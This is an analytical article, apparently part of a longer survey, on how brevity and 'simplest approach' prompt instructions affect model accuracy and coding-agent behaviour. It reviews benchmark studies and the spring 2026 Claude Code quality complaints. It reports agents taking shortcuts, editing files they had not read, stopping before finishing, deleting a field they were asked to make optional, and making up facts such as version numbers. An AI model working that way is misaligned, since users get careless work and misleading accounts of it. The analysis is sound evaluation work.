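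Their conclusion is hard to apply to every instruction. GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 4.6 are both newer than Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate of needless edits ranged from 11.5% to 63.5% depending on a sentence or two of instructions. Perhaps newer models need less advice about how to work but still depend heavily on the prompt to judge when the work is done.

### Advice about messages that spreads to the work

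A passage like "Output efficiency" could give an agent a general preference for doing less, so that it reads fewer files or runs fewer tests.

Cho and colleagues measured a milder form of this spread, from one quality of a message to another. Besides the "friendly" and "professional" case, they tested every pairing of 13 styles in eight models. Asking for one style shifted a typical other style by 16.6 percentage points from the 50% expected by chance, and more than half of the pairings showed a statistically significant shift of at least 10 points. The similarity of the two style words explained only 12.9% of the variation, so a developer couldn't have predicted most of these shifts from the words alone.

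Cho and colleagues think this happens because the same words express several qualities. A warm, chatty phrase makes a reply friendlier but also less professional. When they tried to restore the lost quality, they often weakened the one they had asked for. If this explanation is right, it doesn't extend easily to an agent's actions, because actions such as opening a file aren't expressed in words that carry a tone. Cho and colleagues tested single replies without tools, and they left out "concise", "short" and "detailed" to hold length constant. Their results therefore can't show whether "be concise" makes an agent check less.

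Cursor's experience with GPT-5 suggests that a model can write short messages without also writing terse code. Cursor's users found GPT-5's messages too long, while its code was too terse, with many single-letter variable names. Cursor set verbosity, an OpenAI setting for the length of the final answer, to low and added an instruction to write code with "high verbosity". OpenAI reports that this produced short updates and more readable code. Because Cursor made both changes, the case doesn't show whether the low setting alone would have made the code even terser.

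The exemption for code and tool calls in Claude Code's prompt looks like a similar precaution, but an agent can write each tool call in full and still make fewer of them.

### Less reasoning before the choice

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If an instruction shortens this reasoning, the model may choose the first fix it generates without comparing it with another.

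Instructions can shorten the text a model writes. *SEER* (2025) added a system prompt asking models to reason as concisely as possible and avoid unnecessary steps. This shortened most models' reasoning on programming problems, but usually only slightly. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, whose reasoning shrank by more than half on one set of problems. *SEER* suggests that this model responded so strongly because it has a built-in control for reasoning length. The prompt mentioned reasoning directly, so an instruction to write short messages or use simple approaches might have less effect.

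It is much less clear that the missing text was useful. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a method that shortens reasoning without any instruction, by adjusting the model's token probabilities as it writes. On seven benchmarks, it removed 31% of the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B without reducing accuracy. The paper's analysis suggests that the method mostly removed repeated checks and kept the useful ones. An instruction to be brief might be less selective. Removing all reasoning can also lower scores. Large models in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) scored 66.5% with brief reasoning and 61.7% with none.

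Some instructions have the opposite of their intended effect. OpenAI warns that GPT-5 uses extra reasoning on prompts with vague or contradictory instructions because it looks for a way to satisfy all of them. Adding "keep it simple" to a prompt that also includes "be thorough" could therefore make the model think for longer, partly about how to reconcile the two instructions instead of about the task.

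More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to better actions. Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four levels of reasoning effort, and the share of already-fixed bugs it correctly left alone rose from 61.5% at the lowest level to 65.8% at the highest, which was not a significant change. Adding the no-change option had raised that share by 28 points. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, all the models with adjustable effort took shortcuts more often at high effort than at low, although the difference was within the margin of error for half of them. However, the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest shortcut rates with reasoning switched off.

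## What brevity instructions do to correctness

Researchers have tested brevity more directly than any other general instruction, mostly by asking chat models single questions with and without a line such as "answer briefly". In one study, such lines made some models up to 20% worse at resisting false claims. In another, they lowered scores by less than two points out of 100, and in a third, they made large models 26 percentage points more accurate. Much of this variation comes from which questions the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

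### Questions with a false premise

The worst result comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. *Phare* tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025, none of which reasoned before answering. The models were asked about satirical news stories in English, French and Spanish as if the stories were true. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country does, but a model that accepts the premise might name Italy and describe a secret agreement with President Macron.

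Each model gave about 430 answers under neutral prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and about 446 under prompts for short answers, with wording such as "briefly" or "in a few words". Three judge models then voted on whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

Asking for short answers significantly lowered the scores of 11 of the 17 models. The evidence was strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro, where a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also among the 11. Scores did not fall significantly for Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max or the older of two versions of DeepSeek V3. Some of these six may still have got slightly worse, since a test of this size could easily miss a drop of five percentage points.

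Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, which could also explain the 20% drop. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore checked 100 verdicts by hand, 50 on answers given under the brevity instruction and 50 on answers given under the neutral prompt, and found three errors in each group. That's a small sample, but a bias big enough to cause the drop would probably have shown up.

The effect also doesn't seem to come from general gullibility. In a separate test, the researchers presented false claims either hesitantly or with great confidence. The confident tone clearly swayed Qwen 2.5 Max, which short-answer prompts hardly affected. The three Claude models showed the reverse pattern.

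Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. A model has to point out the mistake, explain it and give the right information, whereas an answer that accepts the premise can be one word, such as "Italy". Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) describes a choice between a short fabrication and a refusal that looks unhelpful.

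This is plausible, but a correction can also be short, such as "No country has such a plan." Perhaps the models had room for a correction but the prompt discouraged it, because "answer the question in a few words" implies that the question has an answer. Or perhaps they needed more words to work out that something was wrong. A model that doesn't reason first has to do its thinking in the answer, and a one-word answer like "Italy" gives it little chance to notice the problem.

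The data could partly separate these explanations, but Le Jeune and colleagues report a combined score for two kinds of question. The instructions to the judges distinguish questions that are absurd in themselves, such as one about the first canine president of the US, from reasonable questions that a satirist answered absurdly. One of the reasonable questions asks for the second most common cause of death in the US, and the satirical answer was yoga. The correct answer to that question is as short as the wrong one. If short-answer prompts reduce correctness because corrections take more words, they should reduce it mostly on the first kind of question.

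### Ordinary requests

Most requests to a chat model don't contain a false premise. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases*, Morishige and Koshihara (2025) built a broader set of tasks to detect regressions, meaning falls in quality after a change to a model or prompt. Its 80 tasks, each in English and Japanese, include drafting text, writing programs, looking things up, suggesting ideas and playing a persona. They ran three OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini (July 2024), o3-mini (January 2025) and o4-mini (April 2025), with no system prompt and then with "Please write as concisely as possible."

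A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 100. The brevity instruction raised the average conciseness score by 12.37 points, from 44.82 to 57.18, and lowered correctness by 1.7 points. Across the three models, the loss in correctness ranged from 1.2 to 2.1 points, and the gain in conciseness ranged from 8.3 points for o4-mini to 16.9 for o3-mini.

Morishige and Koshihara report no significance test for correctness. However, the scores for each model had a standard deviation of only 6 to 8 points, and there were 480 answers under each prompt. If the spread was similar under both prompts, the standard error of the difference is about

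$$\sqrt{\frac{7^2}{480}+\frac{7^2}{480}} \approx 0.45 \text{ points},$$

so a drop of 1.7 is unlikely to be chance.

It's less clear that the concise answers were wrong more often. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer from another OpenAI model, o3, which had no instruction to be brief. A concise answer could lose a few points for leaving out details in the reference, even if everything it said was true. The average of 1.7 points could also come from many trivial omissions or a few serious mistakes, a difference that would matter a lot to a developer.

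### Problems on which large models improved

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found a large benefit from brevity, but on an unusual set of problems. The study ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks, covering school mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension, and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. It then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, limiting answers to 50 words for mathematics, 10 words for reading comprehension, and a letter plus one sentence for multiple choice.

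Under brevity instructions, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. The large models dated from November 2023 to December 2024 and included Llama 3.1 405B. The paper's explanation is that large models otherwise write too much and introduce errors as a result.

These numbers are hard to generalise because the 115 problems are ones that large models tend to get wrong. Almost any change to the prompt could therefore correct more answers than it could spoil. The study didn't test an irrelevant change, such as asking for a formal tone, which would have been a useful comparison. The paper also acknowledges that it chose the large models partly because they rambled more than most, and it calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper bound.

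*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* did not run the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems. If brevity had no effect on those, the gain over all five benchmarks would be

$$26.3 \times \frac{115}{1485} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

A loss of only 2.2 points on the other problems would cancel the gain. Large models did well on many of those problems, so their scores had plenty of room to fall.

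The reversal in the title comes from even fewer problems. Large models overtook small ones on two of the five benchmarks, which contributed 13 and 11 problems. On BoolQ, the reading comprehension benchmark, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. The paper suggests that the extra words were useful there because those questions require a model to connect several sentences of a passage.

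Some of the improvement with the brief prompts may also come from answers that were easier to score. For the 68 of 115 problems that were multiple choice, the ordinary prompt gave the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for a letter. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter in it. A manual check of 200 responses found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly, but any errors would tend to be concentrated in problems selected for low scores.

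*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) also reports that short answers were as good or better, but its scoring is a bigger problem. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on five sets of factual questions. "Answer briefly" shortened answers by about 38% on average and "Only provide the minimal answer" by about 60%, and quality scores mostly rose.

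The quality score measures overlap with a reference answer. It is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's words that match the reference and recall R is the share of the reference that the model reproduced. If the reference is four words long, a correct 40-word answer that contains all four has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.18. A four-word answer that matches only two of the reference words scores 0.50. On one of the question sets, the references averaged four tokens, so shorter answers could score higher there without being more accurate. Poddar and colleagues caution that the score is no substitute for human evaluation.

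### How much room a task needs

The results conflict less if the effect of brevity depends on how many words a good answer needs. "How many metres is 29 cm?" needs only one number, and extra text gives the model more chances to say something false without making that number more correct. A question with a false premise needs at least a short objection, and BoolQ's questions may need a few sentences of reasoning. Morishige and Koshihara's mixture of ordinary tasks falls between these extremes, and so does their result.

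*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, cites a study by Lee and colleagues, who varied the prompt to get reasoning of many different lengths. They found that each task had a minimum number of tokens that a model needed to solve it, which they called the task's "token complexity". A brevity instruction would then be harmless until it pushed the model below that minimum.

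If so, Phare found a large effect partly because it asked only questions where a short answer was risky. Including many easy questions in the average would have hidden much of the harm.

### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning in a separate block, which many products hide from the user. An instruction to "be concise" could therefore shorten only the answer or both the answer and the reasoning. The older models that Phare tested had no separate reasoning that the instruction could leave intact.

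In Morishige and Koshihara's study, brevity instructions reduced correctness by about the same small amount in all three models, even though two of them, o3-mini and o4-mini, reason before answering. If brevity did harm only by limiting reasoning in the answer, those two should have lost less. This is weak evidence that reasoning first doesn't prevent the loss, because few of the tasks required much reasoning and the answers may have lost correctness by omitting details.

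The loss of accuracy is clearer when an instruction asks for as little text as possible. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models on basic mathematics problems with an ordinary prompt and with one that began "Answer in minimal tokens. No explanation." The second prompt cut token use by 38–63% and accuracy by 1.4–3.9 percentage points. Some of the removed text was evidently useful even on these easy problems.

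Asking only for concise reasoning had less consistent effects. In *SEER*'s tests on programming problems, accuracy stayed the same or improved for several models, including Qwen3-8B on a set of 164 problems, but the effect varied by model. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) compared successful and failed attempts at coding problems and found that the relation between wordy reasoning and success also differed between models.

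*Concise-9B* (2026) used training, not a prompt, to shorten Qwen3.5-9B's thinking, then found the point in each piece of reasoning where the model had settled on its answer. On average, thinking after that point fell from 7,506 tokens to 3,692, and thinking before it fell from 5,137 to 4,538. About 86% of the reduction was in text the model wrote after settling on its answer.

The other 14% may have mattered on hard problems. When both models could use up to 80,000 thinking tokens, *Concise-9B* solved 25 fewer problems than the original on a hard set (95% interval 1 to 49) and 15 fewer on competition mathematics (2 to 28). The original model often reached a correct answer only after 32,000 tokens. An instruction to be brief could likewise do little harm on most problems and real harm on the hardest, but a prompt may not cut the same parts of the reasoning as training does.

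None of this shows whether a current model would pass Phare's test when told to be brief. A reasoning model could work out in its hidden working that the French story is satire and then write "No country has such a plan". But *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims stated outright, but no better when the question subtly assumed the falsehood, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will question a premise. The second version included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it gives no separate result for short-answer prompts, so it remains unclear whether brevity makes these models worse.

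### From answers to actions

An agent told to be concise can read ten files and then write one sentence about them. Reading the files doesn't make the answer longer, so Giskard's explanation doesn't directly predict that a concise agent will check less.

It does predict that the agent's messages will leave things out. In the monthly report example, a useful final message would mention that the agent hadn't checked how the database stores dates. Like the correction of a false premise, that caveat adds words the user didn't ask for. If the agent omits it, the code is the same but the user has less reason to look for the remaining bug.

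Messages can also affect later actions, since an agent can use what it wrote between tool calls as notes. When several agents work together, one agent's message may be all that another knows about a file. Anthropic set word limits on messages like these in Claude Code, and the limits lowered the score on one of the company's evaluations by 3%.

*Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test with agents. It uses two systems, HyperAgent and BOAD, in which a lead agent delegates work to helpers. It adds "caveman prompting", a fixed instruction to write very tersely, to every agent's system prompt. This simplifies the text that agents write to one another but leaves their reasoning intact. The systems tried to fix the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using two Qwen3.6 models.

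| System and model | Output tokens per task, normal → terse | Bugs fixed, normal → terse |
|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent, 35B model | 48,500 → 37,700 | 66.0% → 66.2% |
| BOAD, 35B model | 28,500 → 24,700 | 69.8% → 68.4% |
| HyperAgent, 27B model | 35,400 → 21,900 | 69.8% → 68.0% |
| BOAD, 27B model | 24,300 → 17,500 | 71.8% → 70.2% |

The terse style cut output by 13% to 38%. In three of the four cases the system fixed seven to nine fewer bugs out of 500, and in the other it fixed one more. Each difference could easily be due to chance, but together they weakly suggest a small drop in correctness. The test checks only whether the code works, so it can't detect a message that leaves out a warning.

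Telling an agent to do less affects its actions more directly than telling it to write less. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) told models to use tools sparingly. The models made fewer calls, but they skipped useful calls as well as unnecessary ones, and accuracy generally fell more per skipped call on hard tasks than on easy ones. The losses from short reasoning were also greatest on hard problems.

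*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested a longer instruction of this type, which set the scope of the task, asked for the smallest sufficient change and told the agent when to stop. On well-specified coding tasks, agents diagnosed the problem and checked their final work as much as with the ordinary prompt, and succeeded as often. But the tasks were easy. Agents with the ordinary prompt succeeded in 96.5% of runs in one large comparison, so the results can show little about whether an instruction helps or which hard tasks it would make agents fail.

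Weinberger and Hozez then tried a task with an ambiguous specification. The project contained a file with the missing requirements, but agents with the efficiency instruction looked for less evidence and didn't open that file. They failed hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five with the ordinary prompt. If the instruction made no difference, all three failures would still fall in that group about one time in twelve, so the experiment needs repeating with more runs. The failures are still informative because the transcripts show that the agent stopped before reading the file that would have changed its solution.

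That instruction was in the user's message and included an explicit stopping rule. "Be concise" has no such rule, so it is less likely to cause the same failure. "Try the simplest approach first" is more similar to that instruction because it also concerns how much work to do, but it has no stopping rule either, and an agent could read the requirements file before deciding which approach is simplest.

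## The Claude Code quality reports of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become hasty and careless. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the harness. One was a system-prompt instruction that limited how much the agent wrote, and an evaluation showed that it made the agent worse at coding. This is probably the best-documented side effect of a system-prompt instruction in a commercial product. But the instruction was in use for only four days, and many of the complaints came before it.

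### Complaints about hasty work

In mid-April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that heavy users found Claude ignoring instructions, taking inappropriate shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. In a Hacker News discussion that included Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, one user said it was time to stop Claude whenever it mentioned the "simplest fix". Another had asked Claude to allow a data field to be empty, and Claude deleted the field.

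According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power. Anthropic denied this but said it had changed Claude Code's default level of reasoning.

Outside measurements of the decline were scarce, and Nolan (2026) cites two in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said that Claude's code quality had dropped 47% on a mixture of defects, security issues and completion rates, but Nolan doesn't explain how the firm combined them. Veracode, which tests code for security flaws, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These scores are nearly equal and come from different models, so they provide no evidence that Claude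 Code got worse in March.

### Who wrote the session analysis

The complaint that attracted the most attention was issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, filed it on 2 April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the GitHub account to her through an earlier LinkedIn post.

Most of the issue was a statistical report on session logs, which the press usually credited to Laurenzo. But *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) introduces the same report as "Produced by claude based on my extensive data". The benvanik account belongs to Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI programs. The Hacker News user noxa, who linked to a script on Vanik's account, also wrote "I'm the author of the report". So it seems that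 Laurenzo filed the report, Vanik supplied the data, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis and drafted the text. *Thinking Depth Regression*, a web page about the episode, divides the credit between Laurenzo and Vanik in the same way.

The report covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April, drawn from four projects, three of them parts of IREE. The work was demanding, mostly low-level programming in which agents ran for half an hour or more without help, with a CLAUDE.md file of over 5,000 words. People who used Claude Code for simpler tasks, such as adjusting a web page, might have had a very different experience.

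Vanik had a theory before anyone else could check the numbers. In the report's introduction, Vanik jokes that any errors are there because Anthropic "doesn't let claude think anymore", and the report ends with a plea in Claude's name for Anthropic to restore its ability to think. This is more of a concern for the report's explanation of the tool-call counts than for the counts themselves, which anyone with the logs could repeat.

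### What the logs show

The main figures are below. Where a cell has a dash, the report gives no figure for that period.

| Measure | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar | 24 Mar – 1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Uses of "simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | – | 4.7 | 6.3 |
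| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

All four measures moved a lot in the direction users had described. In March, the agent made a third of its edits to files it hadn't recently read. The change is too large to be random variation between similar sessions.

It's less clear that the sessions were similar. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, this rose to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The report counts 72 unread edits in the first period (6.2% of the total) and 5,028 in the third (33.7%), which implies about 1,160 total edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. The "good" baseline therefore comes from a small sample, taken when Vanik was working differently.

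The ratio of reads to edits depends especially on the kind of work. Reads fell from 46.5% of tool calls to 31.0%, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. If the share of edits had stayed at 7.1%, the ratio would have fallen only to 4.4. A team that spent early February investigating and March writing code would show some of the same pattern even if Claude hadn't changed. The ratio also fell from 21.8 in the first few days of the data to 6.3 the following week, both within the period that the report calls good.

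Interruptions are more direct evidence of trouble, because a person had to see something wrong and press a key. But people who have lost trust in an agent probably watch it more closely and interrupt it sooner.

Some of the report's most quoted numbers are much weaker evidence. Vanik wrote a stop hook, a script that blocked Claude from finishing when its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. However, Vanik added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and the report describes the hook as unnecessary during the good period. Unless somebody searched the old logs for the same phrases, the earlier count of zero may only mean that the hook didn't exist yet. The report's counts are also inconsistent, adding up to 149 by category and 176 by day.

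The report also gives an 80-fold rise in requests to the model, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But it counts 5,608 user prompts in February, and a prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February request count is almost certainly missing most of the requests.

Finally, Claude's use of the word "simplest" rose from 2.7 to 6.3 per 1,000 tool calls, or by 133%. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports this increase as 642%, but that figure is for the users' prompts, where the report's rates work out to a rise from about 4 uses to 19. Some of Claude's increase could come from repeating users' wording, because by March the messages it was reading complained about "simplest" fixes.

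### Reduced thinking as the explanation

The report attributes all of this to shallower thinking. It argues that when a model thinks less, it takes the action that requires the least work, such as editing without reading, stopping before it has finished, or choosing the simplest fix instead of the correct one.

In early March, Claude Code began to leave the text of Claude's thinking out of the session files. The text was missing from 1.5% of thinking blocks on 5 March, 58.4% on 8 March and all of them by 12 March. To estimate the length of the missing text, the analysis used the length of the signature, a string of code stored with each block. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12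 March it was about 600.

Cherny replied to the issue on 6 April and posted the same reply on Hacker News. Cherny wrote that the hidden-thinking change affected only what users saw, not how much Claude thought, and that it reduced delay because Claude Code no longer needed summaries of the thinking. Cherny added that a model analysing these logs might not realise Claude had been thinking when the text was missing.

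The report's own estimates support Cherny on the first point. The median length of the thinking was 560 characters just before Claude Code hid it and about 600 afterwards, so hiding the thinking doesn't seem to have shortened it. This undermines the report's opening claim, which ties the loss of quality to the date the thinking disappeared. But the large drop in length came in February, when the text was still in the logs, so missing text can't explain that drop.

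Cherny pointed to two real changes to explain that drop. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think instead of having a fixed budget. On 3 March (4 March in Anthropic's later account), it lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Only the first change came early enough to affect late February. Because it coincided with a new model, its effect can't be separated in the logs from the effects of other differences between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor.

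The median thinking length can fall even when a model thinks about hard problems for as long as before. Adaptive thinking is supposed to save effort on easy steps, and adding many brief thoughts about trivial edits lowers the median. The median can also miss a reduction in thinking, because a step with no thinking produces no block and isn't counted.

Cherny soon found an example of such steps in five sessions that a user had sent in because they had gone badly. All of the requests had used high effort. Cherny reported that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off as a temporary fix. One person replied that this made a huge difference. Another, apparently the user who had sent the sessions, tried it and got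 similarly poor results.

Other users reported that more effort didn't help. A research manager at Microsoft wrote on X that Claude was "extremely sloppy" even at maximum effort. Laurenzo wrote in the issue that no combination of effort settings had removed Claude's preference for the easiest path, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The person posting as noxa said the poor sessions had occurred at maximum effort with adaptive thinking disabled. If those settings were in place from the start, neither of Cherny's two changes can explain the decline. If Vanik adopted them only after the trouble began, the changes could explain why the decline began but not why it continued.

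That user believed Anthropic was reducing thinking when its computers were busy. The report's data on this are mixed. After 8 March, estimated thinking was shortest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, which the report attributes to heavy internet use in the US. But it was longer during working hours (a median of 589 characters) than outside them (485), the reverse of what users had suspected.

### Anthropic's three causes

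Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to a session |
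| Word limits on the agent's messages | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less text |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. On 6 April, Cherny was still calling medium a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic reversed the change the next day. Users could have raised the setting themselves, but most kept the default even after Anthropic added notices about it. The loss of quality came from a setting rather than an instruction, and Anthropic had accepted it before regretting it.

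The second problem was a programming error. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop Claude's older reasoning once, to reduce the text to process when the user returned. Instead, it kept dropping reasoning for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block.

Suppose the user with the faulty monthly report comes back from a long lunch and asks Claude to continue. Claude reads the database layout and works out that orders include a time of day, so the one-character fix won't be enough. That conclusion disappears when Claude thinks about the user's next message. The database layout is still in the conversation, but Claude would have to work out again what it means for the fix. In a transcript, Claude could easily appear to have preferred the simple fix.

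The bug also cost users money, because requests with missing reasoning no longer matched the stored text that providers charge less to process. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The third change was the system-prompt instruction, which told Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released the same day, tended to write a lot.

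Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the harness had caused them, not the models. Anthropic said the problems did not affect its API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude.

### The word limits and the 3% result

Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks before releasing them, and its evaluations had shown no regression. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations with ablations, in which it removed individual lines from the system prompt and reran the same evaluation to measure each line's effect. On one evaluation, the word limits had lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed them in the 20 April release.

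This counts as a side effect because Anthropic meant to change the length of the messages, not the quality of the code. The result also concerns one identified line, unlike nearly all the complaints.

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of tasks and runs, and "3%" could mean three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. It mentions a drop on only one evaluation and doesn't say how many it ran. When a company tests many prompt lines on many evaluations, a few results will show small drops by chance. The matching drop in a second model makes chance a less likely explanation, but both models attempted the same tasks, so the two results aren't fully independent.

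Anthropic also writes that the limits hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't say what those changes were. The 3% figure therefore applies to the word limits in one prompt, and the same two sentences might do more or less harm in another.

Anthropic only hints at why the limits did harm. It says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes the model "smarter on hard problems", which suggests that some of the text was useful to the model as well as to the reader. The limit on text between tool calls is the more likely cause, since agents can use that text as notes. Unlike the limit on final responses, it also had no exception for tasks that needed more. But Opus 4.6 lost as much as Opus 4.7 did, so the newer model's extra wordiness can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic has not published results for each limit separately.

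A 3% drop is also hard to reconcile with the tone of the complaints. If it means percentage points on a set of coding tasks, the agent failed three more tasks in every hundred. A company with millions of sessions should care about that, but an individual user would be unlikely to notice it, let alone call the product "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Laurenzo did. The harm could have been greater on long or difficult work than on the tasks in the evaluation, but Anthropic's figures can't show whether it was.

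### What the findings don't explain

The word limits did not cause the March complaints, because they took effect on 16 April, two weeks after Laurenzo filed the issue and two days after Nolan's first article. The last session in Vanik's data also predates them by 15 days.

The other two causes don't fit that data very well either. The ratio of reads to edits fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. It rose to 3.2 the following week, then fell to between 1.6 and 2.5 from March onwards. Lower effort may have contributed to the later decline, and the bug could have affected the final week, but most of the fall had already happened. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the analysis "align closely" with the three causes, which is true,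 but their timing doesn't match.

Three explanations for the February drop remain plausible: the new model, adaptive thinking, and the larger and more varied workload Vanik was giving Claude. Anthropic's account doesn't discuss any of them. It covers reports "over the past month", so it may not have been meant to explain February.

The account also doesn't mention the instruction "Try the simplest approach first". Its link to the complaints is unproven, though users complained about simplest fixes and Claude wrote "simplest" more often. On 2 April, roman01la had already blamed the system prompt and published eleven edits to it. The line was in Claude Code by 20 March, so some of Vanik's later sessions probably ran with it. But the session analysis doesn't examine the system prompt, and the drop in reading would be evidence against this line only if Anthropic had added it in mid-February,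 which nobody has established.

Some evidence also suggests that the habit wasn't specific to Claude Code. The user who warned about the phrase "simplest fix" had noticed it with Opus 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot and other tools. Another user had run Claude since December through a different harness, which had hardly changed, and found the models unusable by April for many of the same reasons. Those products include neither Claude Code's system prompt nor the three changes that Anthropic identified. These are only two people's impressions, but if they're right, at least part of the problem was in the model or in how it allocated its thinking, and the line in the prompt may have made the problem worse or had no effect.

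The 3% result doesn't measure the effect of the "simplest approach" line, because it comes from a test of the word limits. Anthropic removed lines to learn the effect of each one, so it may have tested this line too, but it hasn't published a figure for it. It has since cut the prompt by about 80%, as Willison also noted, so it has little reason to test the line now.

InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the word limits. The user quoted lines such as "short and concise", which aren't the word limits. Claude Code had asked for short and concise responses since at least early 2026, so Anthropic could have removed the limits and left the older wording in place. The user wrote a script to counteract five supposed failures and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as confirmation that the word limits did harm, but the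 script addressed several other instructions at once, and the limits were apparently already gone.

### Why Anthropic missed the problems

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Someone with a long-idle session in late March and someone who started a new session in mid-April might both complain that Claude had become careless, though different changes were responsible.

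The bug was especially hard to find. It got through code reviews by people and by AI, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use inside the company. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other, a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug and confirm it as the cause. Someone in the GitHub issue asked Cherny to confirm that no other internal changes might explain the decline, and Cherny replied "Confirmed".

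Anthropic released the word limits without detecting their side effect because its original evaluations were too narrow. Employees hadn't noticed it either, although they had worked under the same limits in an earlier version of Claude Code. Anthropic acted roughly as a careful developer would. It suspected a side effect, tried the instruction internally, ran evaluations for weeks and found nothing. People can't notice a 3% drop while they work, so only an evaluation with the right tasks could have revealed it.

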